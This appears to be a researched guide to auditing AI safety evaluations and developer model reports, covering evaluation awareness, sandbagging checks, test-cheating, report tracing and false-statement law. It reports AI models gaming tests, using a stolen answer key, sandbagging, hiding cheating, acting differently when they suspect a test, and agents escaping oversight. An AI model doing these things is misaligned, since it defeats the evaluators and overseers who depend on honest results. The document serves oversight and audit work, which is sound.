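Evaluators also measure how often models think about testing without being asked to, usually by searching their written reasoning. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. We can't rank the models by these figures because they come from different developers' tests, but both suggest that awareness can grow as training continues.

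A model may recognize that it is being tested even if it rarely says so in its written reasoning. O'Brien cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5 has significant awareness of being tested that it does not always state.

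Anthropic has also looked for test awareness inside its models, using a method that turns activations into readable text. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026), the method found signs of test recognition on about 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified and 16% in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. The low figure for real conversations makes this fairly strong evidence that the models recognise tests. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) warns that some internal measurements may pick up the format of a prompt instead of awareness, and recommends using several methods together.

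Whether awareness changes behaviour is less clear. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo in which suppressing the model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behaviour, and inserting such reasoning reduced it. According to TheZvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic suppressed the corresponding activations in that model and found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on open models in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most a small effect on the models' answers.

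Models that try to game a test can also misjudge what it measures. Forkast reports that in one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely mistaken about what Apollo was measuring in about 70% of the samples where it tried to game the test. A model that makes this mistake could make itself look worse than it is just as easily as better.

High awareness alone therefore doesn't invalidate a result, but the evaluator must find out whether the model would act differently if it didn't suspect a test. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* reports that Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. Apollo was right to say this openly, because reporting only that it had found nothing serious would have sounded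 like a pass.

### Compare the test with real use

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as:

ED = P_T − P_D

P_T is how often a behaviour occurs in conditions that look like a test, and P_D is how often it occurs on the same tasks in conditions that look like real use. The differential is P_T − P_D. Suppose a model acts deceptively in 5% of test runs, and the developer's limit is 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%, which is well over the limit even though the model passed the test.

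The evaluator has to score the model's behavior under test and in real use separately, because an average over both can hide a difference between them, however many runs it includes. A model that behaves well in every test and never in real use averages 50% over an equal mix of the two, the same as a model that behaves well half the time in both.

It is difficult to create convincing real-use conditions before release. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a simulated workplace whose transcripts the tested models could not reliably distinguish from real ones. But AISI found that models, when asked, could still recognise an alignment test from the task itself. A request to sabotage a colleague's research, for example, looks suspicious even in a realistic workplace.

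OpenAI starts from real conversations instead. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removed the last reply and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. An automated grader then counted violations. The forecast for harassment, for example, was about 8.6 violations per 100,000 replies. To check the method, OpenAI compared simulated and actual rates for the older GPT-5.5. The typical error was a factor of 1.2, so if the simulation gives 10 violations per 100,000 replies, the actual rate would typically be about 8 to 12.

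This method estimates a chatbot's behavior in ordinary conversation well, because the model is responding to a real user's words. It is much less informative about agents, since a single new reply can't show what a model would do over hours of work with access to a company's systems. It also requires private data that only the developer has, so an outside evaluator should ask to choose the sample and check the grader's decisions.

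Evaluators should also vary who appears to be asking. Krywko reports that Transluce gave models the same tasks and changed only the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models answered people from AI companies more cautiously. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. An evaluator who uses only a known account may therefore see more cautious behaviour than the public does.

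Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real use can't anticipate new problems. Both are right, and a safety case needs evidence from both tests and ordinary use. A sample of ordinary use will probably contain no attempt to build a weapon, but it can show whether the model remains as polite and cautious as it was in tests.

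### When the model cheats

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. The model obtained the answers during the test, so this was not contamination. Counting those answers as successes would overstate its research ability. Nobody knows whether it could have found them without the key, so counting them as failures might understate that ability.

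UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by an action that is out of scope or against the rules. An automated monitor searched transcripts of AISI's hacking tasks and found that every model tested had attempted to cheat. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The measured rates are minimums because the monitor misses some attempts.

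Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor way to detect cheating. The models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often didn't mention the forbidden action, so reading it is not enough either. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, but evaluators often don't have time to do this before a release.

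METR ran into this problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. METR gives the model software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve of roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, b sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which that probability is one half.

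METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. For example, the model exploited its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
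| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change the measured horizon. Suppose ten tasks each take a human 16 hours, and the model solves two honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on six. If cheating counts as failure, the model's success rate is 20% and its horizon would be below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon would be above 16 hours. If the evaluator discards those attempts, the rate is 50% and the horizon would be close to 16 hours.

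METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The lowest counts every cheating attempt as a failure, although the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. The highest credits the model with work it didn't do, and is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval for that estimate extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

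METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be correct, but it deserves less weight than a measurement METR made itself.

METR also took some comfort from how visible the misbehaviour was. OpenAI had noticed and reported incidents of cheating and concealment, so it would probably notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. This argument is awkward because it leaves developers with no test result that would reassure METR. METR responds that evaluators need deep access to internal systems so they can check whether training removed the bad behaviour or only its visible signs.

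### What to write when the checks find nothing

How much a clean result means depends on how often the checks catch a sandbagging model and how often they wrongly flag an honest one. If p is the probability of sandbagging before the checks, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then the probability after a clean result is:

p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose the probability p that a model is sandbagging is 10%, and the checks catch half of all sandbagging models and wrongly flag a fifth of honest ones. A clean result lowers the probability from 10% to about 6.5% (0.05 ÷ 0.77). A flag raises it only to about 22% (0.05 ÷ 0.23), so the model is still more likely to be honest. Checks of this quality don't give an evaluator enough evidence to clear a model or accuse a developer.

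Evaluators can estimate d and f for their own checks by running a small version of AISI's game, in which someone else supplies a mix of honest and underperforming models. The estimates will be uncertain, and a real case may be harder, but without them a reader can't judge how much weight to give a finding of "no sign of sandbagging".

How this affects the report's other conclusions depends on what they claim. A finding that the model *can* do something dangerous still holds if the model didn't cheat. A finding that it *rarely* misbehaves is weaker if the evaluator could not compare the test with real use. A finding that it stays below a safety limit may be completely wrong, as in the example of 5% and 25%. If the evaluator had no way to make the comparison, Vishwarupe and colleagues would call the claim undetermined, and the report should use that word or a similar one.

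AISI's statement about its own capability results is a good model. It says that *to the best of its knowledge* no model has cheated in them without AISI catching it, and it explains how it checked. A report on sandbagging could be worded like this:

> We found no evidence that the model underperformed on our 60 hacking tasks. We tried three harnesses, trained a copy on one worked solution for each type of task, and read all 600 transcripts. In a blind trial, these checks caught 5 of 10 models that were sandbagging and wrongly flagged 2 of 10 that were not. We could not examine activations or compare these results with real use. We report the highest score we obtained, which may be below the model's true ability.

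A developer that quotes only the first sentence would leave out most of what the evaluator found, so the contract should require the developer to quote the limits along with the result.

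## Check the published report against the evidence

A developer can run sound tests and still publish a misleading model report, or a misleading statement of compliance, in which it declares that it followed its safety framework. An auditor should trace each claim back to its evidence to find false statements, then check whether the report leaves out any of the evidence.

### Trace each claim, then look for what is missing

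The auditor first lists every factual claim, splitting sentences that contain several. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on a coding model, states that the model was the first to pass all of the company's thresholds on three hacking evaluations. That sentence contains five claims: OpenAI had set thresholds, the model passed each of the three (three separate claims), and every earlier model had missed at least one.

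Each claim should be traceable to a specific test record or internal decision. A score should be traceable to the records of particular runs, and a statement that safeguards are sufficient to the minutes of the meeting where they were approved. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. The score refers to accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-problem version, within an index from the firm Artificial Analysis.

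Next, the auditor recomputes the numbers. OpenAI published pass or fail results for four models on 15 simulated attacks. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12, which matches the stated 80%. But according to the text, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved an attack called Leaked Token, while the table lists GPT-5.2-Codex instead. The text is probably wrong, because the two models' published pass rates, 60% and 53% respectively, match the table. If the text were right, they would be 67% and 47%. The discrepancy doesn't affect GPT-5.3-Codex's result.

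The denominator also needs checking. GPT-5.2-Thinking's reported 47% pass rate is 7 out of 15 attacks, but the table has no result for it on four of them. On the 11 attacks with results for every model, it passed 64% and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 91%, which narrows the gap between them from 33 points to 27. In another test, OpenAI disclosed that it ran only 34 of 40 challenges and attributed this to technical problems. The model averaged 90% on those 34, so its score on all 40 could be between about 77% and 92%, depending on the missing six.

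The auditor should then compare drafts with the final text and look for claims that grew stronger without new evidence. If a draft says "we could not rule out" an ability and the published version says "we found no evidence" of it, the auditor should ask who changed the wording and why. An editor may only have wanted to shorten the sentence.

To find unreported tests, the auditor lists every test in the run log, the registered plan and outside evaluators' invoices, then ticks off those that appear in the report. The developer has to explain the rest. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a case where this would have helped. In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When asked about new risk evaluations, Google said the existing ones applied,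 then added that its further tests had confirmed the model was safe. Outsiders can't judge this without seeing those tests. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released a week later with its own model report. The article presents the work of the Midas Project, which campaigns on broken safety promises, but deployment records would show whether the suspicion is correct.

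An evaluator without access to internal records can at least point out which results are missing from the published report. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, lists the developer's results alongside its own. For the Chinese model GLM-5.2, it noted that the developer had reported no results on cyber benchmarks.

### What a report should contain

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, offer a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Among other things, a report should state:

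- the exact model version, and which safeguards were active;
- the number of runs and the uncertainty of the result;
- what result would have disproved the conclusion, and whether the developer fixed this in advance;
- how long people had to interpret the results before release;
- any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer should show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement. Developers then can't cite security to leave out details that nobody has checked. But STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a report could meet all 28 criteria and still describe a useless test.

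In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, but the documentation for individual tests met fewer. Google's best-documented test met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and Anthropic's met 11 of 23. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM. The companies had published their reports before it existed, so the results measure reporting habits at the time rather than broken rules.

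None of the three reports specified a concrete result that would have disproved its conclusions. This is the most serious gap for an auditor, because a developer that never committed to one can explain away almost any score.

Reporting is also poor outside safety testing. Reuel and colleagues examined 101,843 published results, mostly from general benchmarks, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so an auditor will rarely find a second published score to compare with the developer's. When several organisations did report the same measure, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

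*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) used language models to score the documentation of 50 models and found the largest gaps in safety topics such as deception. It scored xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic at about 80% and most other companies below 60%. These scores are weaker evidence than Reed's, because Reed and colleagues read the reports themselves and asked the companies to dispute anything they thought was wrong.

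### True sentences that mislead

| Published sentence | What it leaves out | Document that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| "Independent experts tested the model" | They had three days | The evaluator's contract and the access log |
| "Our filter blocked 92% of dangerous requests" | It blocked 30% of those about pathogens | The results for each category |
| "The model stayed below our risk threshold" | The developer raised the threshold after seeing the score | Dated versions of the threshold, and the time of the test |
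| "The evaluator found no sandbagging" | The evaluator warned that its checks miss half of all cases | The evaluator's full report |
| "It scored no higher than the last model" | An easier question format hid the improvement | The benchmark's instructions and the scores in other formats |

The 92% in the table could come from a test with 900 requests about hacking and 100 about pathogens. If the filter blocks 891 of the hacking requests and 30 of the pathogen requests, it blocks 92.1% overall but only 30% in the category that could kill the most people.

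OpenAI's report on o3 is an example of the last row. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which models chose a single correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later asked the models to identify every correct answer. According to Reed and colleagues, o3 then scored 44% and o1 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report got the wrong impression that o3 was no better than o1, but there is no sign of deception, because OpenAI had named the format it used and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards.

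A developer can also change a threshold by making an exception to it. Gallagher reports that xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. An auditor would ask xAI for a document from before the test that states this exception. Without one, xAI would appear to have invented the exception to fit the score.

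The time spent testing matters most when testers find nothing, because a few days of failure prove little. But it also needs checking when they succeed, as in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex. Testers spent 1,375 hours attacking a monitor that blocks dangerous requests and found six complete universal jailbreaks (techniques that defeat a safeguard on a whole set of prohibited requests), or one per 229 hours or so. OpenAI concluded that bypassing the monitor took "a high level of effort". But AISI needed only about 10 hours to build a jailbreak that worked on about 78% of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 tries at each. AISI had practised on earlier models, so the 10 hours understates its effort. OpenAI published both results, so a careful reader can see that its conclusion was too generous, but quoting the conclusion alone would be misleading.

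In the same document, Apollo Research reports low rates of covert deception but adds that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology. A summary could easily omit that caveat. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that developers and evaluators may disagree about which findings belong in a summary, and that relevant context can be left out as a result. The auditor should therefore get the full report from the evaluator, not from the developer.

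### How many claims to check

A model report may contain hundreds of claims, and tracing them all takes time. Suppose 5% are unsupported and the auditor picks 59 at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one unsupported claim is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

The formula assumes a very long report, so the chance is slightly higher in a shorter one, about 97% if 15 of 300 claims are unsupported. By the same formula, the auditor would need to check 299 claims to have the same 95% chance when only 1% are unsupported.

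If all 59 claims check out, the auditor can be fairly confident that no more than about 5% of the report's claims are unsupported. In a report with 300 claims, that still allows for up to about 15 unsupported ones. If three of the 59 fail, the best estimate is about 5%, but the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 14%, so the auditor should check more claims. The auditor must also draw the sample and keep it secret until the developer has handed over all the records. Otherwise, the developer could alter the evidence for those 59 claims.

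Sampling works for estimating how careful the authors were, but it is a bad way to check a claim on which the release depended. A sample of 59 claims from 300 has only about a 20% chance of including any particular one. If the only false claim is "the filters were active in every public version", the auditor would probably miss it and might praise the report because the other 299 claims are true.

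The auditor should check every claim about which model the evaluators tested, whether it crossed a danger threshold, which safeguards were in place, whether the developer followed its framework, and what outside evaluators concluded. The auditor can check a sample of the other claims. A sample of published claims can't reveal a test that the developer left out, so the auditor has to search the whole log for unreported tests.

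### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. California's SB 53 makes such frameworks binding, so this could also have broken the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

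The argument is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The row covers models with "High" cybersecurity capability, which could remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. Its safeguards column requires protection against misaligned models for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But the risk column beside it refers to models escaping OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

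OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, less cautiously, called it the first model that "hits 'high'". In the introduction to the model report, OpenAI said it was "activating the associated safeguards". Much later in the report, it wrote that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. In a note, OpenAI then explained that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy.

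OpenAI told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed. It also admitted that it had no robust test for that autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker model had already topped rankings for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

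The Midas Project's reading fits the safeguards column better, because that column has no condition about autonomy. But OpenAI's reading has some basis, because the framework requires staff to choose safeguards by working out how the harm could happen, and the only misalignment harm in that row involves autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary from before the dispute, lists misalignment safeguards for High models but adds "probably".

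Another part of the framework weakens OpenAI's defence. It lists a lack of autonomous ability as one of the claims a safeguards report can make to show that a misaligned model would be safe. OpenAI could have made its argument in such a report, with evidence, for its internal Safety Advisory Group to review before the release. An auditor should find out whether it did.

These documents could settle most of the dispute:

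- **The Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasoning**, which the framework commits OpenAI to record, would show whether the group considered these safeguards and how it read the rule.
- **The capabilities report** would show which proxy tests OpenAI used for autonomy, and whether it had set a limit beforehand.
- **The safeguards report** would show whether it covered internal use at all. OpenAI has published only a summary of the part on cyber safeguards.
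- **Drafts of the 2025 framework** would show what its authors meant by the disputed row.
- **Internal usage records** would show whether the deployment was "large-scale".
- **The edit history of the note about ambiguity** would show when somebody first proposed that reading.

The date when the group first recorded the narrower reading matters most. If the group recorded it before approving the release, OpenAI was at least applying a rule it sincerely believed in. If it first appeared after someone noticed that the safeguards were missing, the note would look like an excuse.

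Outsiders have none of these documents. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that reports on internal use are hard to confirm without access to the models and systems involved. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards. An auditor who is still waiting for the records could write:

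> OpenAI treated this model as High in cybersecurity. The safeguards column of its framework requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment and contains no exception for models without long-range autonomy, though OpenAI says it intended one. OpenAI states that its internal monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. It also states that it has no robust test of long-range autonomy, so we could not confirm that the exception, if valid, applies. We have requested the Safety Advisory Group's records and have reached no conclusion about intent.

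This gives readers the important facts without accusing anyone of lying, and it could have been written in the week of the release.

### Grade the discrepancy and hear the developer

| Grade | What the auditor has found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The evidence contradicts the claim, and nothing suggests that anyone meant to mislead | The text credits Leaked Token to the wrong model |
| Unsupported claim | No adequate evidence exists, though the claim may be true | "The model lacks long-range autonomy", without a robust test |
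| Suspected deception | Records suggest that someone knew the claim was misleading, or hid the evidence | An executive reads the failed test, then deletes it from the draft |

Even researchers who study good reporting make errors. Reuel and colleagues count 101,843 results in their abstract but 101,955 in their introduction, and 10 interviews in one place but 12 in another. For errors like these, an auditor should ask for a correction and investigate no further.

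The auditor should judge the seriousness of the consequences separately from the grade. An honest mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point, needs fixing immediately if it makes a dangerous model look safe, while a deliberate lie about a minor benchmark may endanger nobody. The auditor should not give any of the three grades to a disagreement about what a rule means until there is evidence of bad faith. Based on the public evidence, the argument over OpenAI's safeguards is such a disagreement.

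The direction of the errors can help with the grading. If innocent errors were equally likely to help or hurt the developer, at least nine out of ten would favour it only about 1% of the time (11 ÷ 1,024). But staff are quicker to notice mistakes that make their company look bad, so the errors that reach publication will tend to be flattering even at an honest company. A one-sided pattern is a good reason to read the drafts and messages, but not enough to allege deception. The auditor should leave it to regulators and courts to decide whether a statement was unlawful.

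Before publishing a discrepancy, the auditor should send the developer the exact claim, the conflicting evidence and the proposed grade, and allow perhaps ten working days for an answer. The developer may have a record that the auditor never saw. If it produces one, the auditor needs to check that the record existed when the developer made the claim. Brundage and colleagues want the company's responses documented and, where appropriate, included in the final audit record, so that readers can see each objection and how the auditor dealt with it. Even journalists who contact the company first can give its response too little prominence. On the day Nolan's article was published, Fortune changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation and moved the company's denial higher up.

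An auditor who suspects deception should secure copies of the drafts, logs and messages before revealing the suspicion, then raise it with the board or its safety committee instead of the people who wrote the report. The developer still gets to answer before publication, but by then the auditor has copies that would reveal any changes to the evidence.

Brundage and colleagues say that if the developer refuses to hand over a document without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards allow. The auditor would then grade the claim as unsupported and publish the refusal. A refusal alone should not raise the grade to suspected deception, because the developer may be protecting a customer or following bad legal advice.

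## Decide whether a false statement is unlawful

Suppose a developer writes in a model report that "independent testers found no significant risk". The testers had no ties to the company and did find no significant risk. But they had only two days, and they tested a checkpoint from March, while the developer released one from May. Whether the sentence is unlawful depends on who published it and for whom, what it left out, whether the omission matters, what the developer knew, and which law a prosecutor or plaintiff uses.

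### The elements under California's SB 53

Section 22757.12(e) of SB 53, in Public.Law's copy, contains two bans. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about how it implements or complies with its safety framework. Both bans cover only developers, so an evaluator who publishes the same false statement does not break them. The bans apply regardless of audience, so a developer could break the law in a sales presentation or a letter to a senator as well as in its model report.

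The sentence is about catastrophic risk if the two-day test looked for help with biological weapons, but not if it looked only for offensive language, however misleading the sentence may be. The developer could also argue that "no significant risk" is too vague to be about catastrophic risk. That argument would be hard to win if the sentence appeared in the model report, because the law requires that report to summarise the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments.

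A literally true statement can still break the ban, which covers misleading statements as well as false ones. A reasonable reader would assume that the testers had the released model and enough time to find problems. If the developer had written nothing about the testers, it probably would not have broken this ban, because it would have made no statement. But a large developer must summarise in the model report the extent to which outside evaluators took part, so leaving that out would break a different rule.

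SB 53 does not define "materially". Courts will probably borrow from consumer and securities law, where the test is roughly whether a fact would matter to a reasonable person making a decision. One way to judge this is to estimate how much the omitted facts change the conclusion. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model has a dangerous flaw. Testers would find the flaw 80% of the time if they had six weeks, but only 20% of the time if they had two days, and they never report a flaw that isn't there. If they find nothing, the probability that the flaw exists is:

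- after six weeks: (0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%
- after two days: (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 26%

A reader who assumes the test was thorough would underestimate the danger by a factor of about three, and the outdated checkpoint makes the error worse. The omission should therefore count as material. It would matter much less if the same report described a second team that had tested the May version for six weeks and also found nothing.

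California does not have to prove that the developer meant to mislead anyone, but the ban exempts a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was also reasonable under the circumstances. If the person who wrote the statement had read the testers' report and knew the dates, there was no good faith. If that person sincerely believed that the testers had the final model, the company may have acted in good faith, but it is hardly reasonable for a large company to publish a safety claim without checking it against the testers' report. The exemption fits best if the testers named the wrong checkpoint and the developer had no reason to doubt them. The section doesn't specify who has to prove good faith, though California courts usually expect proof from the party that claims an exemption.

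The exemption covers only statements, so it does not excuse a large developer from complying with its framework. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI could have broken the law if it misread its framework, even if it sincerely believed that it had complied.

Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the ban but can't be fined under that clause. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), shows that opposition led to a weaker version of these rules, with the maximum penalty lowered from $10 million and a good-faith exemption added.

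### The same sentence under other laws

| Law | When it covers the sentence | Main question in the case | Who can act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | It concerns catastrophic risk or the safety framework | Was the omission material, and did the developer act reasonably and in good faith? | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
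| Illinois SB 315 | It is materially false | Was the omission material? | Attorney General | Civil penalty |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | It is likely to deceive the public | Would a reasonable customer assume a fuller test? | Public prosecutors, and customers who lost money | $2,500 per violation, in prosecutors' cases only |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Customers may rely on it | Did the developer have the evidence that the sentence implies? | The Commission | Usually an order first, then over $50,000 for each breach of it |
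| US securities law | Investors may rely on it when they trade | Did the developer know of the omission, or recklessly ignore it? | The Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors who lost money | Investors' losses, plus penalties |
| EU AI Act | The developer gives it to the European Commission in answer to a request | Was the answer incorrect, incomplete or misleading, at least through negligence? | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

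The compulsory Illinois audit covers the state's ban on false statements, so from 2028 the auditor will have to compare the developer's public statements with the evidence. The auditor should find the missing two days and the wrong checkpoint before a prosecutor does.

**California's Unfair Competition Law** forbids "unlawful", "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices. The word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff treat a violation of almost any other statute as unfair competition. To show that a practice is "fraudulent", a prosecutor only has to show that members of the public are likely to be deceived, without proving intent or finding a victim. A private plaintiff has to prove more. A hospital that bought access to the model because of the sentence could sue for its money back, but a citizen who bought nothing could not.

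A developer might argue that its safety reports are contributions to public debate, which the US Constitution protects. Nike made a similar argument after critics accused it of misdescribing conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 the California Supreme Court held that Nike's statements were commercial speech, which the state may hold to a stricter standard of truth than political speech. The parties settled before any court decided whether the statements were false. A developer that describes its own testing to potential customers is in much the same position as Nike, though a court might treat a research paper differently.

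The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law nationally, set out its test in its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and would affect their choice of product. The Commission presumes that express claims matter to consumers. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a claim before making it, and a company that cites tests must have the amount of testing its claim implies. "Independent testers found no significant risk" implies that the product on sale was adequately tested, so a two-day test of a different checkpoint would not support the claim.

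**Securities law** applies when a company sells shares, including in a private funding round. The main federal rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids untrue statements of material fact and half-truths that omit a material fact. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the total mix of information. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), whether an event that may never happen is material depends on how likely it is and how large it would be.

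Suppose the dangerous flaw from the earlier example would cost the developer $2 billion in repairs and delays. An investor who believes the 8% figure expects a loss of $160 million, while one who knows the 26% figure expects $520 million. The $360 million difference is 12% of the value of a company worth $3 billion, but only 0.036% of the value of one worth $1 trillion. The omission could therefore be immaterial to the shareholders of a very large developer but material to public safety. Lawyers who check a safety statement only for its effect on the share price may approve one that violates SB 53.

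A statement phrased as an opinion can still be unlawful. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead investors if the speaker doesn't believe it, or if the speaker omits facts about its basis that investors would expect to hear. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Similarly, a company could mislead investors by saying "We believe that our model poses no significant risk" if it based that belief on two days of testing without saying so. The plaintiff also has to prove that the company knew of the problem or recklessly ignored it, so the testers' report and the emails about it would be the most important evidence.

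**The EU's AI Act** lets the European Commission request information from a developer and fine it for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, even if the developer was only negligent. The Act doesn't expressly require the mistake to be material, but the Commission must consider how serious it was when setting the fine. If the Commission asks what outside testing took place and the developer replies with the invented sentence, the answer is plainly incomplete. If the developer only posts the sentence on its website, it has not answered a request, so a case would more likely rest on national consumer law.

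### What the penalties amount to

For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum is €600 million (0.03 × €20 billion), or about 11 days of turnover. The alternative maximum of €15 million applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million. A $1 million penalty under SB 53 equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion. Even if a court counted the same sentence in a model report, on a website and in a letter as three violations, the penalty would be trivial for such a company, and the publicity would probably hurt it more.

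California's penalty for unfair competition is even smaller, at up to $2,500 per violation, but there can be a very large number of violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, calculated at $1,250 for each deceptive communication. If a developer emailed the invented sentence to 200,000 customers in California, the maximum would be $500 million. A judge could choose a much lower figure or count the mailing differently, so nobody can predict the penalty from the statute alone.

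### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments under constant oversight. The state claims these assurances were misleading because OpenAI failed to follow its own policies and kept testing when it had evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It also claims that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped.

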